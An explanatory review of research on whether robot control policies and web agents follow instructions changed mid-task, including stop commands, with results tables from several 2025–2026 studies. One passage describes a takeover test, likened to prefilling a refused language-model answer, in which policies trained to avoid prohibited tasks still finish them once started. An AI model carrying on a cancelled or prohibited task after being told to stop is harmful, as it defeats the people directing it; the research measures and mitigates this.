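# Testing whether robot and agent policies respond to instructions revised mid-task

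## What counts as responding to an instruction revised mid-task?

Robots and software agents sometimes receive a new instruction before they have finished the old one. For example, a person might ask a robot arm to fetch an apple, then ask for an orange instead when the gripper is halfway there. A robot that responds to the revision turns away from the apple and fetches the orange. *DeRail* (2026) uses this example to introduce the problem that current robot systems do much worse when they must switch tasks partway than when they do either task alone.

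In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar case in simulation. They told a robot to put the alphabet soup in a basket and, while it was reaching, told it to fetch the salad dressing instead. When the new instruction came at step 8, the robot followed it in 7 of 10 trials. When it came at step 16, with both objects still in plain view, the robot followed it in only 1 of 10 trials, and in 7 it put the soup in the basket as first instructed.

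The learned part of such a robot is its policy, which maps the robot's observations and an instruction to its next action. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot motions. Engineers usually make one by taking a model trained on images and text and training it further on robot data. A world-action model, or WAM, is a policy built on predicting future video as well as actions. Both learn mostly by imitation learning, in which someone records demonstrations of a task and training adjusts the policy until it reproduces the recorded actions. A rollout is one run of the policy, from a starting state to success, failure or a step limit.

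Many of these policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of actions that the robot usually completes before the policy receives new camera images. An instruction that arrives mid-chunk cannot affect the robot's actions until the chunk ends, unless the software discards the remaining actions. *DeRail* discards them when the instruction changes, so any persistence in its results comes from the policy rather than from leftover actions.

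The software counterpart is a language-model agent, which works through a task over many steps by calling tools, clicking or editing files. A revised instruction usually reaches it as another message in a long record of what it has already read and done.

The robot experiments would call "fetch the apple" the source instruction, "fetch the orange" the target instruction, and the point in the rollout where one replaces the other the switching step. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying ability steerability and defines it state by state. A state is steerable toward a task if the policy, given that task's instruction in that state, completes the task with at least a chosen probability α. The same policy can therefore be steerable at one moment and unsteerable a second later, which is why the timing of a change matters so much in the experiments.

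### The kinds of revision

Most robot experiments study the swap of one task for another, but people also change their requests in other ways. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents on websites, distinguishes additions to a request, corrections of a mistaken request and retractions of a detail. *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* points out that a correction need not name a new goal. It can supply a constraint, such as an object to avoid, or a hint, such as a point to pass through on the way. The remaining kinds of revision are pausing, cancelling and inserting an urgent job.

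| Revision | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect to a new task | "Get the orange instead" | Drop the old goal, free the gripper if the new task needs it, do the new task |
| Add a requirement | A shopper also wants a KitKat | Keep the finished work, check that it still fits the request, do the extra part |
| Correct an error | "That's not trash," as the robot lifts a bowl | Reverse the mistaken step and apply the correction to the steps that remain |
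| Retract a requirement | A buyer drops a price limit | Stop enforcing the limit and reconsider the options it excluded |
| Pause | "Hold on a moment" | Stop acting, keep a safe grip on any object, keep the place in the task |
| Cancel | "Never mind" | End the task, leave things in a safe state, report what is already done |
| Insert an urgent task, then resume | "Answer the door first" | Set the old task aside safely, do the urgent one, return to where the old task stood |

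Nearly all of these are more complicated when the robot is already holding something. *SwitchVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot holding a cookie box when the user asks for a lemon. Conventional policies may waver between the two or drop the box. A person would put the box down and then pick up the lemon, and *SwitchVLA* has the robot do the same. If the robot is touching an object that the new instruction does not call for, it reverses its recent motions, and if its gripper is empty, it goes straight to the new task.

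That rule works when the user asks for a different object. It fails when the user still wants the bowl but wants it on the stove instead of the cabinet, because the robot should then keep hold of the bowl and carry it to the stove. Pausing raises a similar problem, since a robot that relaxes every motor on hearing "stop" will spill the glass it was carrying.

Many of a software agent's actions can't be undone. Suppose an agent is emailing a meeting date to twelve clients, and the user changes the date after five emails have gone out. If the agent only puts the new date in the other seven, it has followed the latest instruction but left five clients with the wrong date. It should hold the remaining emails, tell the user about the five already sent, and send those clients a correction, asking first if the user's wording leaves any doubt about whether they want one sent. Zou and colleagues stress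 that clicks and typed entries on a website have lasting effects, but the updates in their test only supply information and never invalidate work already done, so the test doesn't cover cases like the five wrong emails.

"Cancel" is ambiguous. A user who says it halfway through an online order may want the agent to stop ordering, or to undo what it has ordered so far. Stopping is usually safe in either case, so a sensible agent stops first, then asks whether to undo what it has already ordered.

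### How strict the tests are

Published tests differ on how much a system must get right. *DeRail* counts a switch as successful when the robot completes the target task, so a robot told to switch from an apple to an orange could pass even if it dropped the apple on the floor. The *SwitchVLA* test by Li and colleagues is stricter. The first task must reach the intended phase without a mishap, the robot must then back out or move on as that phase requires, and it must then complete the second task. A dropped object or an unexpected halt counts as a failure.

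Li and colleagues, who ran the soup trials, also score completion of the new task, and they name three other outcomes. In capture, the robot carries the old task through to the end. In freezing, it stalls or redirects too late. In tidal disruption, it switches successfully but with jerky, discontinuous motion, which would count as a clean pass in a plain success rate but is hardly one for a robot working next to a person.

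Speed also matters. Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Language*, reserve "real-time" for robots that can take in new language about three times a second or faster. If a test checks only the final state, a robot might pass even though it finished the old job before starting the new one. That delay may be tolerable when the new instruction is "put the cup on the shelf instead", but not when it is "leave that alone", because the robot will already have done what it was told not to do.

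A robot that does not reach the orange may have ignored the new instruction, or it may have been unable to carry it out from where it stood. The two failures look the same to the user. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, find that a policy that reliably completes a task from its standard starting states can be unable to complete it from the physical states left by a previous task. They call such states task islands. Chen and colleagues analyze only policies that are already competent at each task from the states in that task's own demonstrations, and they assume that the remaining failures reflect poor steerability. This restriction excludes policies that never learned to fetch oranges, but not policies that can fetch them only from positions that occur in the orange-fetching demonstrations.

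### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the problem

A standard benchmark gives the policy one instruction at the start of an episode and checks whether it completes the task. A policy could therefore ignore all language input after the first second without lowering its score.

The score may not even show that the policy used the first instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Encoded but Not in Control* that a completed task is weak evidence that the policy followed the instruction, because it may have guessed the task from the scene. If a table holds one cup and one saucer, for example, the policy could guess that the cup goes on the saucer. Their remedy is to change the instruction while keeping the scene fixed. Revising the instruction mid-task is a similar but harder test, because the robot's position then also points to the old task.

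Three existing benchmarks supply most of the raw material for the tests of revision.

LIBERO-Goal, part of a simulation benchmark for robot arms, has ten tasks in the same tabletop scene, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, opening a drawer and turning on a stove. Researchers can therefore swap one task for another without moving any object.

CALVIN is a simulator and dataset for long chains of manipulation tasks specified in language. Lynch and colleagues count about 20,000 labelled trajectories in the dataset. Researchers can also build their own scenes in the simulator; *DeRail* built one with three coloured blocks and a button on a table.

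WebArena-Lite is a set of 165 human-verified tasks on five websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's content-management system and a street map. A program checks each result by matching the answer or the page address, or by running a test. By default, an agent can call its language model up to 30 times per task.

None of these includes an instruction revised mid-task, so researchers have to add one. The addition matters because the three VLAs that Chen and colleagues examined all score above 90% on LIBERO-Goal with fixed instructions, but none of them switches reliably between the same tasks.

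### From interruptible service robots to switching tests

Designers built interruptible robots before learned policies existed, and by the late 1990s they were already describing modes in which a human supervisor could stop the robot or rearrange its plan. *ExpressMM* (Pashangpour, Wang et al., 2026) reviews several later systems, including one that ran on CoBot, a mobile service robot. When a person stopped the robot and spoke to it, the software interpreted the sentence as a question about the robot's status, a cancellation or a new task, then rescheduled the robot's task list. A new task could start immediately or wait for the current one to finish.

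A system that Thierauf and colleagues published in 2024 handled spoken corrections during navigation, fetching and meal assembly. It recognized when an utterance was a correction, replaced the original goal or action and, where necessary, generated steps to undo earlier work before continuing.

Both systems stored the task as an explicit list or plan whose entries a program could delete, reorder or reverse. A VLA has no such plan to edit; it receives the instruction as an input alongside the camera images, and only training determines whether changing the instruction changes the motion.

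In 2022 Lynch and colleagues showed that a learned policy could accept new instructions from a person at any time while a robot pushed blocks around a table. They noted that earlier work typically assumed that the instruction would not change once the robot had started. A person could talk their robot through making a smiley face over several minutes. They estimated a 93.5% success rate over 87,000 different instructions.

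To collect the training data, operators drove the robots for about ten minutes at a stretch without resetting the table between tasks, and annotators later marked out short behaviours in the video and described them as commands. Many of these behaviours must therefore begin in the middle of some other activity, roughly as they would for a robot whose user has just changed their mind. But the setting also made switching tasks easier, because the arm moved in a flat plane and pushed blocks with a cylinder, so it never held anything it would have to put back. The 93.5% figure is also for short instructions, not for reversals halfway through one.

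Shi, Ichter and colleagues (2025), in *Hi Robot*, brought mid-task feedback to robots that grasp objects. An upper model takes the user's words and the camera images and produces a short command such as "pick up one slice of bread", which a lower vision-language-action (VLA) model turns into motion. The upper model runs again every second, or immediately when the user speaks. When a user said "that's not trash", the robot put down the bowl it was holding. After an interjection such as "leave it alone", the user could signal that the robot was free to return to the earlier command.

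A human evaluator who did not know which method was running scored 20 trials per task for each method. *Hi Robot* scored higher than a VLA that ran without the upper layer and did not react to live feedback. But the scores cover whole trials of cleaning, sandwich making and shopping, so they do not isolate what happened after an interruption. The design also relies on the lower policy to follow each new short command, whatever the arm is doing when the command arrives.

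Some later work on interruption measures people's impressions of the robot instead. Pashangpour and colleagues built a robot that replaces the rest of its plan when the user speaks. They evaluated it by having 23 engineering students watch a live demonstration and fill in a questionnaire about how clear, useful and safe the robot seemed. The questionnaire did not measure how often the robot obeyed a changed instruction.

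*SwitchVLA*, in June 2025, was among the first papers to test directly how policies handle a change of instruction. Li and colleagues issued the second instruction before contact with an object, during contact or after the action, and found that two established VLAs performed worst once contact had begun. *ReSteer*, *Causeway*, *DeRail* and the soup experiment followed in 2026, as did the first benchmark of interruptions for web agents, from Zou and colleagues.

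## How often do robot policies change course when the instruction changes?

Three studies have tested mid-task instruction changes on the same simulated tabletop, LIBERO-Goal, and each also included trials on physical robots. They found that policies that complete at least 90% of tasks under a fixed instruction often fail when the instruction changes after the arm has started to move. The failure rate depends heavily on when the instruction changes.

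The same few models recur. OpenVLA-OFT is a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, an openly released VLA. π0 and its successor π0.5 are VLAs from the company Physical Intelligence.

### Before, during and after contact

In *SwitchVLA*, Li and colleagues tested nine pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, changing the instruction early (before contact with an object), mid (during contact) or late (after the first action). They ran each pair 12 times at each moment, so each switching rate from the simulator is based on 108 trials. They then repeated the test at two workstations with Franka arms, using four tasks, and so 12 ordered pairs, at each. There they used their own re-implementation of π0 and also tested Diffusion Policy, an older imitation-learning method that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random guess.

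| Policy and setting (success, %) | No switch | Early | Mid | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulation | 98.0 | 40.6 | 11.1 | 13.0 |
| π0, simulation | 92.3 | 40.7 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| π0, workstation 1 | 97.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 | 32.0 |
| π0, workstation 2 | 100.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Diffusion Policy, workstation 1 | 93.8 | 13.2 | 4.8 | 13.2 |
| Diffusion Policy, workstation 2 | 83.3 | 49.3 | 0.0 | 34.7 |

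On the physical robots, π0 failed all 288 mid-switch trials, although it almost never failed at the individual tasks. It often dropped objects or ignored the new instruction. The scoring rule explains part of this result, because a robot that drops the cookie box and then fetches the lemon is counted as failing. Under the same rule, a model that Li and colleagues trained specifically for switching passed about half of the mid-switch trials in simulation and over 95% on the robots.

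The scoring rule matters less for early switches, because the robot has nothing to put back. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 still failed about 60% of these switches in simulation. On the physical robots, they often failed because the arm moved to the wrong place.

In a late switch, the old task is already over and the robot only has to begin the next one, which is closer to working through a list of tasks than to changing course partway through one. π0 made the switch about two times in three at the second workstation but only one time in ten in simulation. Li and colleagues point out that the arm finishes the simulated tasks in various poses and doesn't return to a home position in between, so the next task starts from an unfamiliar pose.

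The rates also vary widely between instruction pairs. At the second workstation, π0 averaged 75% on early switches, with nine pairs at 100% and three at 0%. All three failing pairs switch to the same task, picking up a red bottle of gum and putting it on a plate. π0 completed this task in 12 of 12 trials when it was the only instruction, but in 0 of 36 when it replaced another instruction, even though the gripper had not yet touched anything. In simulation, π0's rate for early switches ranged from 8.3% (bowl on the stove, changed to bowl on the plate) to 83.3% (cream cheese in the bowl, changed to pushing the plate).

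Errors compound if the user keeps changing the request. Li and colleagues also ran three simulated sequences of six tasks, with each new instruction arriving while the robot was in contact with something. π0 never got through the first switch. OpenVLA-OFT got through the first switch in about half the trials of two sequences, but got through the second in almost none of them.

### A success rate for every moment and every target

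Chen and colleagues wanted a measure that covers the whole rollout without dividing a task into phases. Let S_i be the set of states steerable toward task i, as defined earlier. A state is steerable from task i to task j if it belongs to both S_i and S_j. For each pair of tasks, their steerability coverage ratio is the number of states steerable in both directions divided by the number of states in which the policy can complete at least one of the two tasks.

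In symbols, the ratio is

|S_i ∩ S_j| / |S_i ∪ S_j|.

A ratio of 1 means that the policy can do either task from any state where it can do one of them. A ratio near 0 means that the policy can do both tasks but hardly ever from the same state, so a user could choose between them at the start but not afterwards. The definition ignores how the robot reached the state, so it effectively treats a switch as a fresh start from an awkward position. This is accurate for a policy without memory, but less accurate for one that carries information over from earlier steps.

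Chen and colleagues estimate steerability from a sample of states, since nobody can list them all. The policy begins a source task, such as opening the middle drawer. At a series of time steps, they switch the instruction to each of the other tasks and run the policy 10 times from that point for each new instruction. They record the results in a matrix, where each cell gives the share of the 10 rollouts in which the robot completed a given target task after a switch at a given time. The steerability score for the source task is the average over all cells.

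This takes many rollouts. Ten tasks give 90 ordered pairs, so each additional switching time adds 900 rollouts. The paper's simulation results draw on 18,000 rollouts, which would correspond to 20 switching times per task.

Chen and colleagues scored three VLAs this way on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA-OFT scored 0.252, MolmoAct, which reasons about space before it acts, scored 0.295, and π0.5 scored 0.403. All three exceed 90% on the same tasks when the instruction stays fixed. So if a user changed the request at a randomly sampled moment, π0.5 would carry out the new request about four times in ten. These scores average over early and late changes, and Chen and colleagues found that the unmodified policies could switch early in a rollout but got much worse at it as the rollout went on. In one example, the robot was taking a bowl to the stove when, at step 17, the instruction changed to moving a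 wine bottle onto the cabinet. The policy continued with the bowl until the rollout ended.

They also tested π0.5 on a real arm in a mock kitchen with an oven, a shelf, a sink and a drawer. After fine-tuning on demonstrations of four individual tasks, it completed 90% of single tasks but only 33% of switches. Without that fine-tuning, it completed 21% of single tasks and 7% of switches. Fine-tuning on individual tasks therefore raised single-task success by 69 percentage points but switching success by only 26.

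### From step 10 to step 25

*DeRail* provides the most detailed timing data. It covers the three policies above apart from MolmoAct, and adds two world-action models, Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA. On LIBERO-Goal, each policy works on a source task for a set number of steps, then has up to 300 more actions to complete the target task. The test runs each of the 90 ordered task pairs once at every switching step.

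The second half of the experiment uses the block-and-button scene in the CALVIN simulator. The researchers place the robot in a saved position partway along a path toward the old object, then give it only the new instruction, so every policy starts from the same 240 situations in each range of switching steps.

| Policy (success, %) | LIBERO, step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 | CALVIN, steps 9–15 | Steps 15–21 | Steps 21–27 |
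|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41.1 | 22.2 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 |
| π0 | 72.2 | 32.2 | 30.0 | 13.3 | 22.1 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| π0.5 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast-WAM | 82.2 | 56.7 | 33.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 94.4 | 82.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 25.0 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The rollout videos run at 20 steps a second, so the LIBERO columns span only three-quarters of a second of motion. In that time, π0.5 drops from following nine in ten new instructions to about one in three. Its decline then slows, and it follows 27.8% at step 30, 28.9% at step 40, 24.4% at step 50 and 17.8% at step 60.

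Each pair was run only once, so small gaps in the table mean little. LingBot-VA leads π0.5 by four rollouts out of 90 at step 10 and by 22 at step 25, and the larger gap is harder to attribute to chance. When the researchers repeated the step-25 test of π0.5 with five random seeds, the rate ranged from 27.8% to 36.7%. With a different starting arrangement for every pair, π0's average over the four steps changed little, from 36.9% to 35.0%.

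The ranking of models is less certain than the decline within each one. Policies move at different speeds, so by step 25 a slow one may still be some distance from the old object while a fast one is about to grasp it. *DeRail* acknowledges this effect but describes it as modest. LingBot-VA's advantage does shrink on CALVIN, where every policy starts from the same positions, and by the last range no policy has an advantage.

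The CALVIN results are so much lower partly because CALVIN's step numbers refer to a 30-step path from the robot's resting position to the old object, so at steps 21 to 27 the gripper is 70% to 90% of the way to contact. On LIBERO, when π0.5 succeeded after a switch at step 25, it still took about 130 more actions on average.

Inability to lift the blocks is a less likely explanation for the failures. In a companion test on CALVIN, each policy performed the first part of the old task itself before the instruction changed. The published failure counts imply that π0.5 succeeded about 65% of the time when the change came between steps 3 and 9, but only about 15% of the time when it came between steps 9 and 15. A policy that couldn't lift the blocks would have failed after the earlier changes too.

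The layout of the scene may also contribute. In the main CALVIN test, each block stays close to a fixed spot in both training and evaluation. When the researchers scattered the blocks across the table, π0.5's success rates in the three ranges rose to 44.6%, 22.5% and 6.3%, although OpenVLA-OFT scored below 2% in all three. They had also doubled the training demonstrations per task from 50 to 100, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the layout.

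In a smaller set of physical trials, a robot arm running π0 began to pick up a red or blue block and then received an instruction to pick up the other one. It succeeded in 14 of 40 trials when the instruction changed at step 20 and in 8 of 40 when it changed at step 30.

### What the robot does instead

A robot that fails to follow a revised instruction sometimes finishes its old task instead, as in the soup trials. *DeRail* provides a broader count, from 960 CALVIN rollouts per policy in which the policy carried out the first part of the old task itself. For each failed run, the researchers checked whether the robot ended up completing some task other than the target.

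| Policy | Wrong task completed, % of all runs | Wrong task completed, % of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 15.4 | 17.5 |
| π0 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| π0.5 | 11.5 | 14.6 |
| LingBot-VA | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Fast-WAM | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In more than four-fifths of failures, the robot completes no task within its 180 remaining actions. It may head partway to the new object and veer back, or close its gripper on empty air, as the physical arm did in one of the switches from red block to blue. *DeRail* calls both these partial diversions and completed wrong tasks trajectory hijacking, meaning that the robot gets drawn into the motion of another task. That task is often the one the user has just cancelled, but it can be a third task that nobody asked for. The table counts only completed tasks, so it gives a lower bound on hijacking.

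For at least some policies, completed wrong tasks become more common as the switch comes later. For π0, they account for none of the failures when the switch comes between steps 3 and 9, and for 31.4% when it comes between steps 21 and 27. Since π0 almost never succeeds in that last range, nearly a third of all its late switches end with the robot completing a task the user did not want. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share of failures rises from 11.8% to 22.6%. For the two world-action models, it stays at or below 6% in every range.

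A plain success rate hides this difference, which would matter to a user. Between steps 21 and 27, π0 and Fast-WAM both score 0.0% in the main CALVIN test, but π0 is about 15 times as likely to complete the wrong task in the companion runs. If the user had changed the instruction because the first one was a mistake, a robot that hesitates would usually be safer than one that completes the wrong task. Four simple tasks in one simulated scene are too few to show that world-action models generally fail more safely.

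### Why the figures differ for the same model

The studies agree surprisingly well on OpenVLA-OFT. Li and colleagues report 40.6% for early switches and 11.1% for mid switches, *DeRail* reports 41.1% at step 10 and 12.2% at step 25, and the whole-rollout score from Chen and colleagues is equivalent to 25.2%. Some of this agreement must be coincidence, because the studies ran their tests so differently.

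The gap is wider for π0, whose early-switch rate is 40.7% in *SwitchVLA* and whose step-10 rate is 72.2% in *DeRail*. The requirement to put a held object back can't explain much of this gap, because the gripper is normally empty at that point. Timing is a more likely explanation. *SwitchVLA* counts any moment before contact as "early", whereas step 10 is half a second into the motion, and π0's rate in *DeRail* falls to 32.2% by step 15.

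The choice of task pairs could shift the result just as much. Nine pairs is a small sample from a possible 90 when the rates for individual pairs range from 8% to 83%, and Li and colleagues list one of the nine twice (wine bottle on the cabinet, changed to pushing the plate). They also controlled the simulated arm by specifying joint angles, whereas LIBERO's usual controller specifies gripper movements, so their π0 is not quite the same policy as the π0 in the later study.

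The put-back requirement matters most once the robot is holding something. For example, if the instruction changes from "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl on the plate", a robot already holding the bowl can carry it straight to the plate. *DeRail* would count that as a success. Under the *SwitchVLA* rule as written, the same run would fail because the robot should first undo what it was doing. Both baselines scored 0% on this pair in mid switches.

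The results for π0.5 appear to conflict, with Chen and colleagues reporting a score of 0.403 and *DeRail* reporting rates as high as 90%. The main cause is probably that the tests include different moments. Chen and colleagues sample the whole rollout, while the main LIBERO table in *DeRail* stops at step 25. Averaging all eight steps at which *DeRail* reports π0.5, up to step 60, gives about 44%, close to Chen and colleagues' score. This explanation is incomplete, because it would also mean that OpenVLA-OFT should score lower over a whole rollout than its 21.9% average over steps 10 to 25, but it scores slightly higher.

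### Are later switches always harder?

Policies get worse at following a changed instruction the later the change comes, up to the moment when the robot takes hold of the old object. Every policy in *DeRail* does worse when the change comes at step 25 than at step 10, and worse in each successive CALVIN range. Chen and colleagues see the same pattern across the source tasks in their matrix. They suggest that the robot's early positions are still compatible with several tasks, whereas grasping or touching something commits it to one.

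Whether a policy follows a revised instruction seems to depend more on what the robot is touching than on how long it has been working. In the *SwitchVLA* trials, policies do worst when the instruction changes midway through the task. They do somewhat better with late changes in simulation and much better on the physical robots, where π0's success rate rises from 0% for midway changes to 32% for late ones at one workstation and 65% at the other. By the time of a late change, the robot has let go of the old object.

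Policies are also more likely to switch successfully when the new task needs the object already in the gripper. In one switch from Chen and colleagues' mock-kitchen trials, the user redirects the robot to the sink while it is carrying a bowl to the shelf. The fine-tuned π0.5 managed this in 80% of trials. Only the bowl's destination changes, so most of the original task stays intact. The policy did worse at switches that came before it had grasped anything: 40% from the bowl to closing the oven, 20% from the tea bag to the bowl, and 0% from the oven to the bowl. The individual rates in that paper don't average to its overall figure of 33%, so the exact values deserve some caution, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

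### Which models the tests cover

All three studies used openly released models or re-implementations of them, usually fine-tuned on a small set of tasks in a single scene. Their results do not show how robotics companies' unreleased models would respond, since those models may have been trained on far more varied data.

Among the released models, improvements aimed at other weaknesses haven't made switching more successful. *DeRail* tests two newer relatives of OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO: AVA-VLA, which adds a mechanism for directing visual attention, and OpenVLA-OFT+, whose developers trained it on a wider mix of data for robustness. Averaged over the four switching steps, they succeed 18.9% and 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.9% for OpenVLA-OFT. π0.5 does far better than π0 at every LIBERO step, so general progress in robot models may help. On CALVIN, however, the two are within about a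 percentage point of each other in every range.

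## Do robots stop, hold or wait when told to?

Stopping should be the easiest revision to follow, because a robot can hold its arm still wherever it is. A robot told to fetch an orange instead of an apple may be unable to reach the orange from its arm's current position.

*DeRail* tested whether OpenVLA-OFT would stop moving when told to mid-task. Ordinary demonstrations contain no instruction to stop, so the researchers made 100 short demonstrations of staying still. In each, the arm started somewhere in the area that the LIBERO-Goal tasks cover, the instruction was "remain still", and the commanded motion stayed at zero for 20 steps. The researchers trained the policy further on these and on 50 ordinary demonstrations, so that it kept practising its usual tasks. They then ran 50 rollouts across all ten tasks, changing the instruction to "remain still" at step 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25.

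The robot did not stop. On average, the gripper travelled 7.85 cm in the 20 steps after the instruction changed, 20.44 cm in 50 steps and 41.29 cm in 100 steps. At 20 steps a second, that is a steady speed of about 8 cm a second, so the arm wasn't slowing down. In every rollout, the gripper ended more than 10 cm from where it was when the instruction changed, so the movement wasn't just small tremors adding up.

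In a companion test, OpenVLA-OFT's instruction changed to "remain still" when the robot was partway to a bowl. The robot still lifted the bowl in all 20 trials, the same result as when the instruction did not change. *DeRail* attributes this largely to visual priors, meaning that seeing a gripper near an object prompts the policy to grasp it.

Every rollout in the stop test began with another task, so the test can't show whether the retrained policy would have stayed still if "remain still" had been its first instruction. The policy may have learned the instruction badly. The gripper was also open in all 100 demonstrations, so none showed the robot stopping while holding something.

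### Robots that move without an instruction

Many policies move even when nobody has asked them to do anything. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained models an empty instruction in each of 200 starting arrangements of the LIBERO-Goal scene. They counted a robot as staying still only if its arm stayed within 5 cm of its initial position, touched nothing and completed no task. No model met that standard in any episode.

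Five of the six policies often completed a task that nobody had requested, in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. π0.5, for example, most often put the bowl on the plate. SmolVLA, a small VLA, was the exception, but it didn't hold still either. Its gripper touched the stove before anything else in 198 of 200 episodes.

These policies seem to use an instruction only to choose a task. Jang and colleagues tested two versions of GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. When given the instruction for a different task in the same scene, the two versions completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes. When given impossible instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", neither version ever stayed still, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes. This is probably because every training example pairs an instruction with a movement. Some developers even delete the parts of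 demonstrations where the robot is stationary.

Jang and colleagues tried three ways to keep the robot still when it had no task. One was to add the sentence "if no task is given do not move" before every instruction. Another was a gate that compares the policy's first action chunk under the given instruction with its first chunk under an empty instruction. If the two differ by no more than random variation would explain, the gate treats the instruction as containing no task and holds the arm.

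| Model | Unrequested task completed under an empty instruction (%) | Success on valid instructions (%) | Same, with added sentence (%) | Same, with gate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 73.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 63.0 | 92.5 | 88.0 | 91.5 |
| Evo-1 | 56.5 | 92.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5 | 95.5 | 82.0 | 95.5 |
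| SmolVLA | 2.5 | 75.5 | 1.0 | 67.5 |

The added sentence never kept any of the robots still. It led three models to do more unrequested tasks, and it left SmolVLA almost unable to follow valid instructions. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, but the result suggests that the policies use the sentence as another clue about which task to do.

The gate worked for five of the six models. With those five, it held the arm still in at least 96% of episodes when the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx", and it wrongly blocked at most 5% of valid instructions. With the sixth, π0.5, it let through 34% of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22% of valid instructions.

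Even where the gate works, it can't serve as a mid-task stop, because it relies on the instruction noticeably changing the policy's actions. Jang and colleagues compared the action chunks that their fine-tuned GR00T produced for different valid instructions from the same camera images. At the first step, 11.1% of the pairs were too similar for the gate to tell apart. By step 75, when the robot had usually touched something, that share had risen to 94.6%. A gate running at that point would block almost every instruction, including those the robot should follow.

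The third method was further training. Jang and colleagues replaced 15% of the instructions in the GR00T training data with empty, neutral or random text and made holding still the correct response. Three policies trained this way, which differed only in the random seed, completed no tasks in 1,800 episodes without a valid instruction. But their small residual movements added up, and some policies held still better than others. One kept its arm within 5 cm in at least 87.5% of episodes under every type of input, while another did so in only 1% of episodes under its worst type. All three also failed when the instruction looked like a real task but named an object that wasn't in the scene. They always moved, and they completed some other task in 66% to 70% of episodes.

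A simpler safeguard would block all movement whenever the robot has no instruction. Jang and colleagues calculated that such a lock would have eliminated the empty-instruction cases. But it would still allow "do something", an instruction under which π0.5 completed an unrequested task in 180 of 200 episodes. The lock also checks the instruction only once, when it arrives, and then lets the policy run for the rest of the episode.

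These experiments all began with the robot at rest, so they don't measure stopping. But if an engineer implemented "cancel" by erasing the current instruction, which seems a natural way to do it, a policy that moves when its instruction is empty would probably keep moving.

### Handing control to a policy that holds still

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, trained a policy that stops partway through a task, though not in response to a new instruction. A language model that normally refuses a harmful request may continue the answer if someone supplies the opening words. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot policy trained not to do a task would likewise finish it if the task was already under way.

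To find out, the researchers ran a takeover test in which the original OpenVLA-OFT began a prohibited task and a version edited to avoid that task took over partway through, from the same state. Early takeovers happened ten steps after the gripper first received the command to close. Mid-task takeovers happened halfway between that point and the end of the task.

The results below cover three prohibited LIBERO-Goal tasks: putting the cream cheese in the bowl, putting the wine bottle on the rack and turning on the stove. The "drop or fall" column counts events such as the robot letting go of an object in mid-air or another object falling more than 10 cm. The last column gives success on the nine tasks still permitted.

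| Policy | Prohibited task completed from the start (%) | Completed after takeover (%) | Drop or fall after takeover (%) | Permitted tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 99.2 | 4.2 | 94.4 |
| Trained away from the demonstrated actions (gradient ascent) | 3.3 | 33.3 | 24.2 | 0.0 |
| Same idea in a gentler form, plus practice on permitted tasks (NPO-RT) | 0.0 | 32.9 | 16.7 | 98.1 |
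| Internal representations of the task scrambled (RMU) | 0.8 | 17.1 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Trained to return to its home position (Refusal FT) | 0.0 | 33.3 | 12.1 | 94.4 |
| Trained to hold still (SAFI) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 |

The policy trained to return home shows why both takeover columns matter. It never completed a prohibited task from the start, but it turned on the stove in 97.5% of early takeovers and in every mid-task one. It never put the wine bottle on the rack, so a test that checked only whether the robot completed the prohibited task would have given it a perfect score on the bottle. However, 65% of the mid-task bottle trials involved a drop or a fall.

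Liu and colleagues call their own method SAFI, short for State-Aware Fallback Imitation. It takes ordinary demonstrations of the prohibited task and keeps the camera images and the instruction, but replaces the recorded actions with a command to hold still. OpenVLA-OFT predicts eight actions at a time, each with six numbers for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. If A is the recorded chunk, the replacement chunk Ā is

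Ā(k, j) = h(j) for the six arm numbers, and Ā(k, 7) = A(1, 7) for the gripper,

where k runs over the eight actions and h is the code for zero motion. (The code is not simply a row of zeros, because the policy's outputs are on a rescaled range.) The gripper part repeats the first recorded gripper command through the whole chunk, so a robot that is gripping a bottle learns to keep gripping it.

Training on these chunks alone would teach the robot to hold still whatever it was asked to do. SAFI therefore minimizes the sum of two losses:

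L = L_fallback + L_retain.

L_fallback is the average absolute difference between the actions the policy predicts for the prohibited task and the hold-still chunks it should predict. L_retain is the same measure for the permitted tasks, where the policy should predict the original recorded actions. The two have equal weight. Training took about 12 minutes for each prohibited task.

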